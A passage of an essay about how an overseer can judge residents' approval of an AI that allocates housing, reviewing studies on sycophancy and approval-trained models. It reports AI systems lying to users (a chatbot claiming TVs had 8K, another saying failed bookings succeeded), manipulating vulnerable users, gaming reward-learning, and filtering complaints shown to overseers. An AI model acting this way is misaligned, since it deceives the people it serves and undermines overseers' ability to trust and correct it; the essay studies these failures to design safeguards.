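Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, reported a result that seems to conflict with these studies. They compared four versions of the same AI model. One was told to put accuracy above agreement while remaining respectful, one to flatter people mildly, and one to flatter them strongly, while the fourth had no special instructions. They tested each version on standard sets of questions, then had 200 people discuss policy topics with one version, such as whether a four-day working week should become the standard, and rate it on five-point scales.

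| Version | Test replies that validated the user | Correct test answers after a user argued for wrong ones | Respect, compared with the accurate version | Satisfaction, compared with the accurate version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 82% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 78% | 60% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 94% | 45% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 94% | 9% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

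Participants rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, but did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The strongly flattering version answered factual questions very poorly when a simulated user argued with it, yet participants were about as satisfied with it as with the mildly flattering one. They were discussing policy, so they had little opportunity to notice this weakness.

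In a separate experiment, 198 people each used one of the versions to get feedback on emails they were writing. The quality of the finished emails did not differ detectably between versions.

The apparent conflict most likely arises because the ordinary version was already flattering. On three sets of test questions, it agreed with the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time, while an AI that ignored the opinion would agree about half the time. Cheng and colleagues compared flattery with disapproval, and Ibrahim and colleagues compared it with a version stripped of approving language. Naveed and Fain, who also found a clear difference, compared it with a version that was less agreeable than usual. Approval may rise as an AI becomes more agreeable, then level off around the point ordinary assistants have already reached. The ordinary version also had little room for improvement, with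 an average satisfaction rating of 4.41 out of 5.

Naveed and Fain could have missed a small benefit from flattery, since only about 50 people used each version. The margins of error for the differences in the table are mostly between 0.25 and 0.3 points. The difference in answer quality that Cheng and colleagues found in live conversations would be about 0.3 points on the same five-point scale, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed an effect of that size. But their participants were, if anything, slightly more satisfied with the ordinary version than with the flattering ones, so the results don't suggest such a benefit.

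The subject matter may also have made a difference. Most people care more about whether they wronged a friend than about whether governments should ban single-use plastics, so they may be more grateful for support in a personal conflict.

People may also have disliked the accurate version's manner rather than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain did not vary the two separately, but Cheng and colleagues did, by making some replies warm and others machine-like. This had little effect on ratings compared with whether the reply took the user's side. That suggests tone is not the main explanation, although a friendly reply can still express criticism clumsily.

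### What the ratings mean for an AI with power

None of these studies measures approval of an AI that governs people. Participants could close the chat whenever they liked, and none of the assistants controlled their housing, so the results can't show how many of the district's residents approve out of fear or need. They do show that ratings can be a poor guide to quality even without fear, so the council would still have reason to doubt the 92% even if every resident felt safe.

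Ratings of the district's AI might err in the opposite direction. A resident who doesn't get a flat knows she has lost something, even if the decision was fair, and may give the AI a low rating for it. Residents could then rate the AI higher for giving them false hope than for honestly refusing them.

The council could measure how much the wording of its letters affects approval. Suppose an outside body writes to 1,000 applicants whom the AI has placed on the waiting list. Half get a plain letter with the reasons, and half get the same reasons along with praise for their patience and sympathy for their situation. If 65% of the first group and 80% of the second approve of the AI, the kinder wording has raised approval by 15 points without housing anyone sooner. The council can keep the kinder wording, since kindness has some value of its own, but it should not treat those 15 points as evidence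 that the AI allocates homes fairly.

The outside body would also need access to the supplier's ratings and conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies' published analyses often address the companies' own questions rather than those of outside researchers. In a trial, it let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude conversations. The council could require similar access in its contract with the supplier.

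## AI systems trained on approval

If the district's supplier trains the next version of its AI on residents' ratings, training will favour whatever raises those ratings. If tenants rate each repair, for example, the AI could earn more approval by sending better plumbers. It could also ask for the rating an hour after the visit, before the leak comes back. Or it could spend months telling tenants that three weeks is a normal wait, so that they are delighted when a plumber comes in two. The first method improves the AI's conduct, the second gives a misleading view of it, and the third changes the people who judge it. If all three raised ratings by the same amount, training would reinforce them equally, even if nobody at the supplier intended that.

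Liang, Hu and colleagues show in *RLHS* (2025) how an AI can learn to mislead people about what they are getting. They trained shopping chatbots on ratings given straight after each conversation, with a language model playing the customers. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. During training, customers' satisfaction rose while their purchases suited them less and less. One trained chatbot told a customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution that two of the three on offer had it, when none did.

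The researchers then had real people use a chatbot trained this way. Participants rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average before learning whether their purchase met their needs, and 2.65 afterwards. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64%.

### A standard that the AI can change

These shoppers kept the same needs throughout, so the truth eventually lowered their ratings. It is harder to say what an AI should aim for if it can also change what people want. Most training methods assume that preferences are fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model has five parts:

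- states, s, which describe the situation, such as the housing queue and the repair records;
- standards, θ, which cover everything in a person's mind that affects how they judge, including beliefs and emotions;
- actions, a, that the AI can take;
- a transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next standard, given the current ones and the AI's action; and
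- a score, R_θ(s, a, s′), for how good that step is by the standard θ.

Here one step can have several scores, depending on θ, and someone has to choose which one counts. In the usual model, the score doesn't depend on θ.

Suppose Farid is waiting for a two-bedroom flat. Each month the AI can either help him honestly, which includes warning him about delays and explaining how to appeal, or influence him by telling him that one bedroom is plenty and that good tenants don't complain. One month of influence permanently changes his standard.

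| Score for one month | By Farid's original standard | By the standard the AI could instil |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 6 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 9 |

Over three months, honest help has the higher total if the trainer uses the person's original standard, but influence does if the trainer uses the instilled one.

| Standard used | Honest help | Influence | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original one throughout | 18 | 6 | Honest help |
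| The one he holds at the start of each month | 18 | 2 + 9 + 9 = 20 | Influence |
| The one he holds at the end | 18 | 27 | Influence |

By Farid's current standard, influence loses 4 points in the first month and gains 3 in each later month, so it comes out behind over two months, 11 to 12, but ahead over three. Training the AI to look only a month or two ahead would protect Farid, but Carroll and colleagues show that this doesn't work in general. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so an AI that looks further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

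Judging by the final standard completely ignores Farid's original wishes, and Carroll and colleagues say it gives an AI "carte blanche" for influence. They think ordinary training on human feedback resembles this way of judging, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

The original standard can trap people, although it looks safest. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when training begins, an AI that serves his original standard will keep feeding them to him even if he starts to have doubts. The standard also allows harmful influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

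One could instead accept only changes that every standard favours. But Farid's two standards disagree, so this rule can't rank honest help against influence. Carroll and colleagues add a default, which is what would happen if the AI did nothing. They permit only options that score at least as well as the default by every standard the person could come to hold. They then reject any permitted option if another does better by at least one standard and no worse by the rest.

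The result depends heavily on the default:

- If doing nothing scores 4 by both standards, honest help passes and influence fails, because influence scores only 2 by the original standard.
- If doing nothing scores 4 by the original standard and 5.5 by the instilled one, honest help fails too, and the AI should do nothing.
- If doing nothing scores 1 by both, honest help and influence both pass, and the rule again leaves the choice open.

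The council would have to decide what doing nothing means, which is another form of the baseline problem from the theory of coercion. Even influence might pass if doing nothing means that nobody allocates homes, but the AI has to do much better if it means keeping the old housing office.

The scores also can't show whether a change of standard is bad. The table could look the same for a tutor who pushes a reluctant pupil until she loves mathematics. Carroll and colleagues accept that mathematical analysis alone may not identify the right standard. An overseer has to ask how the new standard arose, just as Bernard Williams's principle requires us to ask how people came to accept power.

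### Goals that an AI cannot steer

An earlier paper, *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), discusses ways to stop an AI from steering what it learns about its own goal. It gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. The child can score 10 with the goal of being a banker but only 1 with the goal of being a doctor, so a child who simply wants a high score would rather hear "banker".

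The paper defines two conditions on such a learning process. The process is *unriggable* if the AI's actions do not change the average of the goals it might end up with. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on facts about the world that the AI can discover but not alter. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the odds of each answer are the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the child can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, the goal depends on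 which one the child asked.

An unriggable process can still allow trickery. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to have the goal that its opponent wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the process is unriggable, but the AI can now achieve its goal by losing on purpose, which is much easier.

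In a simulation, Armstrong and colleagues also found that an AI could gain by not asking. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it learned to avoid them and go straight for the banker's money. An AI trained on approval might similarly learn not to ask for ratings from tenants who are likely to complain.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers tell the AI to pursue the goal that people would have written down if they had never switched it on. The AI can forge a message, but the forgery is no evidence of what people would have written. In the district, the AI would serve the wishes residents would have had without it. Nobody can observe those wishes, though a survey from before the AI arrived might approximate them.

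The drawback is that people lose the power to correct the AI's goal as they go. According to Armstrong and colleagues, a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, perhaps even what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". This seems unacceptable for the district, because residents who discovered that they had asked for the wrong thing would be stuck with it.

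### Manipulation learned from simulated users

The AI in Armstrong's simulation moved around a grid of 12 squares, but Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, had it talk to users simulated by other language models, and repeatedly retrained it on those users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

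Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted support for taking drugs or committing violence, the chatbot learned to encourage them. When its booking tool failed, it told users their tickets were booked. It also left out the dangers of harmful things users were considering, and agreed with extreme political views.

In the version with therapy seekers, the researchers then made only 2% of users likely to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background information, and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In a district of 20,000 residents, 2% would be 400 people. Even if the AI won over all 400 by harming them, overall approval would rise by at most two percentage points, which the council would probably attribute to chance.

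The usual safeguards worked poorly. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often gave the manipulative chatbots about the same scores as before. Adding safety examples to the training data, even when they made up three-quarters of it, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Williams and colleagues also had another AI remove harmful conversations from the data, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

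These experiments can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers' instructions shaped how the simulated users reacted. The researchers also describe one of their settings as unrealistic. These limits are less reassuring given the 2% result, since a few susceptible people may be enough for an AI to learn the behaviour if it can tell who they are.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

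A milder version of this happened with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model whose removal later caused protests. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began fully withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The update also changed how the company used memory and recent data, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

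Approval also helped the update pass its final review. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on whether users liked the responses. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it has become more useful. OpenAI recognised the problem within days because the flattery was obvious and widespread. The company might have taken much longer to notice a change that affected only 2% of users.

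### Whether current training avoids the problem

More recent research suggests that, at least in some models, most flattery develops before any training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) studied three small models whose developers had published the versions from each stage of training. It measured flattery and undue agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Once the models had learned to predict text and then to imitate sample answers, but before any training on preferences, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had afterwards. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

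Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that two kinds of sycophancy arise at different times. Models gave weight to a wrong claim in a question even before they were trained as assistants. At that stage, though, they mostly kept a correct answer when a user objected, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." All the models with assistant training gave in to the objection more often. That training includes imitation as well as learning from preferences, so training on approval may not be the cause.

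People's preference for agreeable responses also varies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human choices between responses. People chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one in all three sets, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Agreement was often appropriate because the user was right.

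The results were different when users made invalid moral claims. Visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, but annotators in a project on diverse values favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Small biases in ratings may still matter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses mathematically how preference training can amplify them and proposes a correction to the training score. The analysis assumes unlimited data, and the correction has only theoretical support so far.

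None of this shows that a supplier could safely train on the district's ratings. Yang and Yao studied small models trained largely on fixed collections of data, but the supplier would repeatedly retrain its AI on ratings from people the AI had already influenced, which is closer to what Williams and colleagues simulated. A preference model built to reward honesty might not prevent the problem, since Anthropic's did little to discourage answers that encouraged distortion.

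### Waiting before asking for a rating

One remedy is to ask people for ratings after they have seen the results. Liang and colleagues trained a second chatbot on ratings given after the simulated customer had learned how a purchase turned out. Real people's initial ratings barely distinguished it from the misleading chatbot trained on immediate ratings (3.69 and 3.74). After learning whether their purchase met their needs, they rated the second chatbot 3.71 and the first 2.65. The regret rate was 23% for the second chatbot and 64% for the first.

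Delaying the rating does not help when the AI changes the person who gives it. If Farid gives his rating after three months, influence gets a 9. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the April update, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That weighting should discourage flattery that people later regret, but not influence that they come to welcome. Han and colleagues suggest that future training could reward user retention, but people also keep using an AI because they can't leave.

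Liang's shoppers received their requirements before they met the chatbot, and this probably matters as much as the delay. The council could likewise ask tenants what they need before the AI advises them. Six months later, an inspector would compare each tenant's home with what she originally said she needed. If a tenant says she has changed her mind, someone independent should ask her why before the council adopts her new standard.

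### Ratings from people who do not depend on the AI

The supplier could instead train on ratings from people in another town, who would have no reason to fear the AI and would judge case records with the names removed. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about outside raters, so it can't target their individual weaknesses and can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This protection is weaker if raters talk to the AI themselves, because the conversation gives it information about them.

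Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study of moral claims suggests that the choice of raters can make a large difference. But the two groups of raters also had different examples and instructions, so the contrast isn't evidence that independent raters are better.

Outsiders also miss facts that tenants know. A record may show that a plumber fixed the heating in two days but omit that it failed again on the third. Tenants should therefore be able to add facts to the record before outsiders judge it. Outsiders have no better claim than tenants to judge questions of value, such as how much privacy a faster repair is worth.

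Using an AI instead of people as the judge would remove the effect of fear, but could again reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement, then trained a small model on the judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised these values than when they played them down.

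### Keeping approval out of training

The council could also forbid the supplier to train on residents' approval, so that approval remains useful as evidence. Meta's experiment with hearts shows why this might work. Han and colleagues tested their heart-predicting model on ten versions of the chatbot that nobody had trained directly to earn hearts. The model's scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the real rate of hearts. Hearts and helpfulness were also generally correlated. But when the researchers trained the chatbot heavily to earn hearts, helpfulness fell, so a rise in hearts was no longer a sign of a more helpful chatbot.

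A ban would have to cover more than training. A supplier that builds 20 versions and releases the one residents like best is still selecting for approval, as OpenAI did when it relied on its user trial. The ban should also limit what the AI remembers about each resident, because an AI that remembers what pleased a resident last month could flatter her even if the supplier never used her ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inserting a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models, without any retraining.

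A complete ban would deprive the supplier of useful information because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to let complaints trigger investigations and to train the AI on the findings. If a tenant reports that her flat is cold and an inspector finds a faulty repair, the AI can learn from the repair without learning to make her happier about the cold.

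An outside body would then survey a random sample of residents, and nobody would use their answers to train the AI or to choose between versions. The survey would still need protection against fear and dependence, because keeping approval out of training doesn't reduce either. The supplier would also see the published result, and its engineers might look for easy ways to raise it. The outside body could make this harder by changing some of the questions each year and keeping the new ones from the supplier until the survey is over.

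## Combining the tests

The simplest way to find out whether residents approve freely is to ask them. Researchers have asked people who joined medical studies or entered psychiatric hospitals whether they did so freely, and the results help explain why an overseer needs other tests too.

### Asking people whether they chose freely

Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman (2009), in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research*, base their model on the law of informed consent. They call a decision involuntary only if it results from an influence with four features:

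- It is external, meaning that it comes from outside the person.
- It is intentional, because someone is trying to affect the decision.
- It is illegitimate, because that someone has no right to act this way by generally accepted moral standards.
- It is causally effective, so it does not count if the person meant to decide that way anyway.

A doctor who threatens to stop treating a patient unless he joins a study is influencing him illegitimately, but a wife who threatens to leave her husband unless he joins a study that treats his drinking may be within her rights.

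Appelbaum and colleagues suggest that an interviewer ask an open question about why the person agreed, then check each influence the person mentions against the four features. The answers are often mixed. One man joined a study of addiction treatment after his boss suggested it. He rated the pressure 5 out of 10 for both importance and unfairness, said half his motivation was his own, and was extremely pleased to be in the study.

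The model would miss much of what could go wrong in the district. Appelbaum and colleagues hold that poverty or a lack of alternatives does not normally make a choice involuntary, since otherwise no poor person could consent to research. By this standard, a tenant who approves of the AI because she has nowhere else to go approves voluntarily. They also cite the case of a man who confessed to murder and later argued that hallucinated voices had coerced him. The US Supreme Court upheld the confession because he had no evidence that the police had coerced him. But a detective who wanted to know whether he was guilty would be unwise to rely on the confession, and an overseer who wants to know whether the AI behaves well would likewise be unwise to rely on approval just because it counts as voluntary.

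The same three researchers interviewed 88 people who had recently joined clinical trials, in *Voluntariness of Consent to Research: A Preliminary Empirical Investigation*. Thirty-one reported an offer (usually of money), three reported pressure and none reported a threat. Of the 85 who rated how voluntary their decision was, 73 called it completely voluntary. This is reassuring about those trials, but the interviews included only people who had agreed to take part. The researchers also acknowledge that they could not have detected influences that people failed to recognise or report.

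They also used a version of the MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale, which Lidz had helped develop for psychiatric admissions. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment*, by Rain, Robbins and colleagues, lists its five true-or-false statements: that the patient felt free to do as they wanted, chose to come in, had the idea themselves, had a lot of control, and had more influence than anyone else. Each "false" answer adds a point to the score. Among 825 patients, those with high scores were no less likely than others to report keeping up their treatment after discharge. People who feel coerced may therefore be as likely as others to keep using a service.

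Researchers can easily reword the scale for other settings, as *Perceived Coercion Among Jail Diversion Participants in a Multisite Study* did for people who entered a programme instead of going to jail. But the total score can mislead. In *Perceptions of voluntary consent among jail diverted veterans with co-occurring disorders* (2017), 88.4% of 69 veterans said they chose to enrol in such a programme, but only 49.3% said it was their idea. The council installed the AI, so hardly anyone in the district would say that using it was their idea, and nearly everyone would score at least one point. The outside body that runs the survey should report the answers to each statement separately. It should also ask about specific sources of pressure, as Dugosh, Festinger and colleagues do in *Developing an index to measure the voluntariness of consent to research*, so that a tenant can say whether the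 pressure came from the AI, a housing officer or a neighbour.

### Influence that people do not notice

How coerced people feel often doesn't match their legal status. *Exploring Patients' Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission* (Silva, Bachelard and colleagues, 2023) cites a review in which about 25% of legally detained patients did not feel coerced and about 25% of voluntary patients did. In *Perceived coercion to enter treatment among involuntarily and voluntarily admitted patients*, only two-thirds of people legally forced into addiction treatment agreed that they had felt pressured by a legal requirement.

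These people may have been right. Someone under a court order may have wanted treatment anyway, and a voluntary patient may have had little choice. Alice, one of the 12 patients Silva and colleagues interviewed, entered hospital voluntarily after a doctor told her she would otherwise be forced to go. Another, François, first protested by flipping over a table, then learned to say "the right things". Staff who judged him by his behaviour might have thought he had come to agree with them.

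A patient can find out about a court order, but a resident who has spent years reading messages the AI selected to reassure her may not know there is anything to report. She could truthfully say that she felt free and in control, and would then score as if she were under no influence.

Brenna, Walton and colleagues (2024), in *Coerced consent in clinical research*, designed an experiment partly because people may not be aware of undue influence. They planned to invite patients awaiting knee surgery to join a fictitious drug study, half of them a week or two before the operation and half on the day, and then ask them questions about pressure. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Coercion in Same-Day Research Consent* lists the trial as completed with 114 patients but gives no results.

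The main measure still relies on what patients say, so it could miss the same influences as the MacArthur scale. But Brenna and colleagues also planned to compare how many people in each group agreed to join. If many more agreed on the day of surgery, the timing must have influenced some of them, even if nobody felt it. The exit test uses the same kind of comparison.

### The district's results

Suppose the outside body now has three figures for the district. When it asks residents directly, 92% say they approve of the AI. A list experiment, which hides individual answers, puts approval at 88%. Among 500 randomly chosen residents who have had a working alternative to the AI for six months, only 61% approve.

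The difference between 92% and 88% suggests that about 4% of residents hide their disapproval out of fear. But a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the true share could be zero or as high as 16%. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 9,600 people, nearly half of a district of 20,000. Undercounting could also explain the gap. In 2015, Frye and colleagues found a gap of 9 points even on their placebo list about Fidel Castro. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reviewed 30 years of list experiments and found that people's reluctance to answer honestly often changed the results by less than 10 points. If residents trusted the survey, the district's result gives little sign of widespread hidden dissent.

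Chance is unlikely to explain the fall from 88% to 61%, although its margin of error is about 13 points. Comparing answers to the same direct question is more precise, and shows approval 31 points lower among people with the alternative, with a margin of about 5 points. If hidden dissent accounts for 4 of those points, the other 27 come from people who would sincerely have approved if they had not received the alternative. Some of them may have persuaded themselves to like the AI because they needed it.

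### Whether the office was simply better

The other possibility is that the staffed office gave better service than the AI. Someone who stops recommending a café after a better one opens was not dependent on the first. Residents may similarly have approved of the AI when they had nothing to compare it with, then changed their minds when the office staff answered the phone and explained their decisions.

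The answers collected two weeks after the offer help separate these explanations. If approval was 86% at that point, six of the 31 points suggest fear or need, and the other 25 are consistent with a better office. But some people may also have needed months to believe that the office would stay open.

The outside body could add a third group of 500 residents who receive monthly figures on the office's waiting times and mistakes but cannot use the office. If approval in this group falls to 70%, learning about a better service is enough to explain 22 of the 31 points. The other 9 could come from being free to leave or from using the office in person.

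If the office were better, the councillors would have less reason to suspect the AI, but they still could not rely on the 92%. That figure would show only that residents preferred the AI to what they had known before, and the council is choosing between the AI and an office that many residents had never tried. With a bad office that lost people's forms, approval of the AI could stay at 92% even among residents who disliked the AI's power over them.

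### Adding advice and disclosure

The outside body could also test whether residents understand what they are approving. It would choose two more random groups of 500, one to discuss the renewal with an independent adviser and the other to receive the disclosure letter about the AI's messages.

| Result | Likely reason | What the council should do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice lowers approval to 75% | Residents had not understood what renewal involved | Offer everyone advice before asking about renewal |
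| Advice raises approval to 96% | Some residents had feared powers that the AI does not have | Publish a plain account of its powers |
| Disclosure lowers approval to 75% | Approval depended partly on messages that residents consider unfair | Stop selecting messages this way and ask again later |
| Neither changes approval | Misunderstanding and selective messages explain little | Look more closely at need and at the quality of the office |

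The council should not add these effects together. If advice and disclosure each lower approval by 17 points, the same people may have changed their minds in both cases, or different people may have. The council could measure the overlap by giving another group both advice and disclosure.

### Which test detects which fault

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses | What could give a false alarm |
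|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about voluntariness | Pressure that people notice and dare to report | Influence they do not notice | Ambiguous statements |
| List experiment | Dissent that people hide | Approval they have talked themselves into | Undercounting |
| Exit offer, after two weeks | Fear and need | Ignorance of better service | Excitement about the new office |
| Exit offer, after six months | Need, and ignorance of better service | Beliefs that the AI instilled long ago | An unusually good office |
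| Independent advice | Misunderstanding | Fear and need | An adviser who dislikes the AI |
| Disclosure | Reliance on selective messages | Influence that people no longer mind | An alarming letter |

When the tests disagree, an overseer should first check whether each one could have detected the suspected fault. If residents say they feel free but approval falls as soon as they can leave, the fall deserves more weight than their statements, because people can need something without feeling pressure. If the list experiment shows a gap of 25 points and the exit offer changes nothing, there are at least two possible explanations. Residents may be undercounting, which a placebo list would reveal. Or they may not believe the office will last, in which case they still have a reason to hide their views.

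Sometimes both results are right. *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* describes interviews with psychiatric patients just after admission and again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 who first said they did not need to be in hospital, 33 later said they had needed to be. But patients' ratings of how coerced they had been barely changed. Residents could similarly conclude that the AI had been good for them and that they had never been free to refuse it. The first conclusion would be evidence that the AI behaves well, and the second would undermine the claim that they gave it permission.

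Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If each of six independent tests has a 5% chance of finding a fault that isn't there, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will. The outside body should therefore decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and repeat any test that gives a surprising result. Agreement between tests can be misleading too, because residents who think the outside body secretly reports to the supplier may give safe answers in every test.

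The most useful figure for the district is the 61% approval among residents who could leave. Some of them may still believe things the AI told them years ago, which the council could check by sending the disclosure letter to half of them. If the letter changes approval little, the councillors can fairly say that about three in five residents approve when they have a real choice. That is a good reason to keep the AI running, but not to make its control permanent. The councillors should also find out who the other 39% are, because a system that most people like may treat newcomers badly.

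### The two errors

An overseer can err by dismissing people's real judgement or by accepting approval the system has manufactured. Discarding the 92% without further tests would risk the first error, because it would ignore residents who like the AI for good reasons and would say so in any setting.

Dismissing people as a group is also a risk in psychiatric research. In *Obstacles, Opportunities, and Ethical Considerations for Genomic Investigations of Individuals Continuously Hospitalized*, Josiassen, Xavier and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers discriminate when they exclude everyone hospitalized involuntarily with severe schizophrenia. They cite evidence that some of these patients can make informed decisions, and recommend assessing each person. But they could not afford to use a standard test of this ability in their own study of 509 patients. Assessing each person can be expensive,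 and an overseer on a small budget will be tempted to trust everyone's approval or no one's.

Accepting manufactured approval is often harder to correct than dismissing genuine support. Residents whose support is wrongly dismissed can protest, and the council can ask them again. But few people will complain if the council accepts approval that the AI produced, and the AI will have more time to shape their opinions.

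### How much proof to require

Let p be the probability that the approval is genuine, A the cost of wrongly accepting it and D the cost of wrongly dismissing it. Accepting the approval has the lower expected cost when

p > A / (A + D).

Suppose that wrongly dismissing the approval does residents 10 units of harm, mainly through delay, and that wrongly accepting it does them 10 units of harm for each month until the council corrects the mistake. Before accepting the approval, the council should be more than 50% sure that it is genuine if a mistake would take one month to correct, and more than 97% sure if it would take three years.

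Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but the formula shows why reversibility matters so much. The time also has to include how long the council takes to notice the mistake, which could be years if residents seem content. Regular exit tests would shorten that time. Making a decision easier to reverse may also take less effort than gathering more evidence for it. For example, the council could renew the AI for one year instead of ten and keep enough trained staff to take over.

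Medical research guidelines vary the requirements in a similar way. According to Brenna and colleagues, the UK's Health Research Authority accepts that people may sometimes agree to minimal-risk research immediately, but may need longer to consider more complex or burdensome studies.

Appelbaum and colleagues would presume that a choice is voluntary unless it clearly meets all four of their criteria for an involuntary one, whereas the National Commission applied the opposite presumption to prisons. Presuming voluntariness suits a tenant's decision about her own affairs, because she should not need officials to approve her reasons for using the AI. It is less suitable when the councillors want to use her approval to extend the AI's power over her neighbours. The councillors should then have to show that her approval is voluntary, with stronger evidence required for powers that are harder to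 take back.

### When the overseers depend on the AI too

Councillors live in the district, so the AI may house their parents and book their clinic appointments. It may also summarise complaints for them and draft the papers they read before voting on whether to renew it. Their approval may then be no freer than the residents', and the AI may affect what evidence they see by leaving some out.

At a minimum, the following parts of the process should be independent of the AI, its supplier and anyone who wants it renewed:

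- **The sample:** The outside body should draw names from the electoral roll and visit addresses that it doesn't cover. The AI's own records may omit people who gave up on it.
- **The questions and random assignment:** Otherwise someone could choose friendly wording, or offer the office to the AI's strongest supporters.
- **The answers:** Residents should reply on paper or in person, and nobody should store individual replies where the AI can read them.
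- **The analysis:** Analysts should not use the supplier's models to sort or summarise comments.
- **Advisers and office staff:** The AI should not manage their work or influence their pay.
- **Money:** The outside body needs a budget for several years that the council cannot cut because it dislikes a result.

Hospital studies offer partial models. In the study by Josiassen and colleagues, none of the researchers provided care at the hospitals involved. Two ethics boards and state officials reviewed the study, and each hospital's research committee, which generally included a patient, could refuse it. Five of the six committees approved it, and the sixth never replied. In the Swiss interviews by Silva and colleagues, one of the two interviewers had been a psychiatric patient. The researchers hoped this would help people speak openly.

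The AI can still supply records that nobody else has, as long as someone checks them. The outside body could keep copies of 50 complaints that residents submitted through the AI, then compare them with the AI's summary for councillors. If the summary leaves out 20 of them, or reduces reports of unheated flats to "minor concerns", councillors should read the complaints themselves.

The final vote can't be fully independent, because the councillors have the authority to decide. But a panel from another town, whose members use nothing made by the supplier, could examine the same evidence and publish its conclusion before the vote. Councillors who disagree with the panel should have to explain why in writing. A disagreement gives residents something to question the councillors about, though it doesn't prove that they are compromised, because the panel may lack local knowledge.

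### When no unaffected group remains

If every town has used the same AI for 20 years, nobody may be left whose opinions it has not influenced. The residents with the office are no longer unaffected either, since they have lived under the AI for most of their adult lives. Some weaker comparisons would still be possible:

- Surveys from before the AI arrived can show what people wanted then, though they may have had good reasons to change their minds since.
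- Researchers can compare homeowners with tenants. If tenants approve more but get no better service, dependence may be the reason, although the two groups differ in other ways.
- The council can withdraw one of the AI's powers at a time in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. It might start by stopping the AI's messages about its own performance for a year.
- People who move in from abroad can give their opinions before they start using the AI and again a year later.

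The council can also reopen staffed offices in a few neighbourhoods and keep them open for a decade. Children who grow up there would learn what dealing with human officials is like, and could eventually judge the AI with some independence. This would be slow and fairly expensive, which is a good reason to keep some offices open from the start.

Until such a group exists, the council should treat residents' approval as nearly uninformative and judge the AI by things that don't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Inspectors can measure the temperature in flats, count the people still waiting for a home after a year, and check how often independent reviewers overturn the AI's decisions. Good results would justify keeping the service running, but councillors should not use that approval as a reason to give the AI more power.
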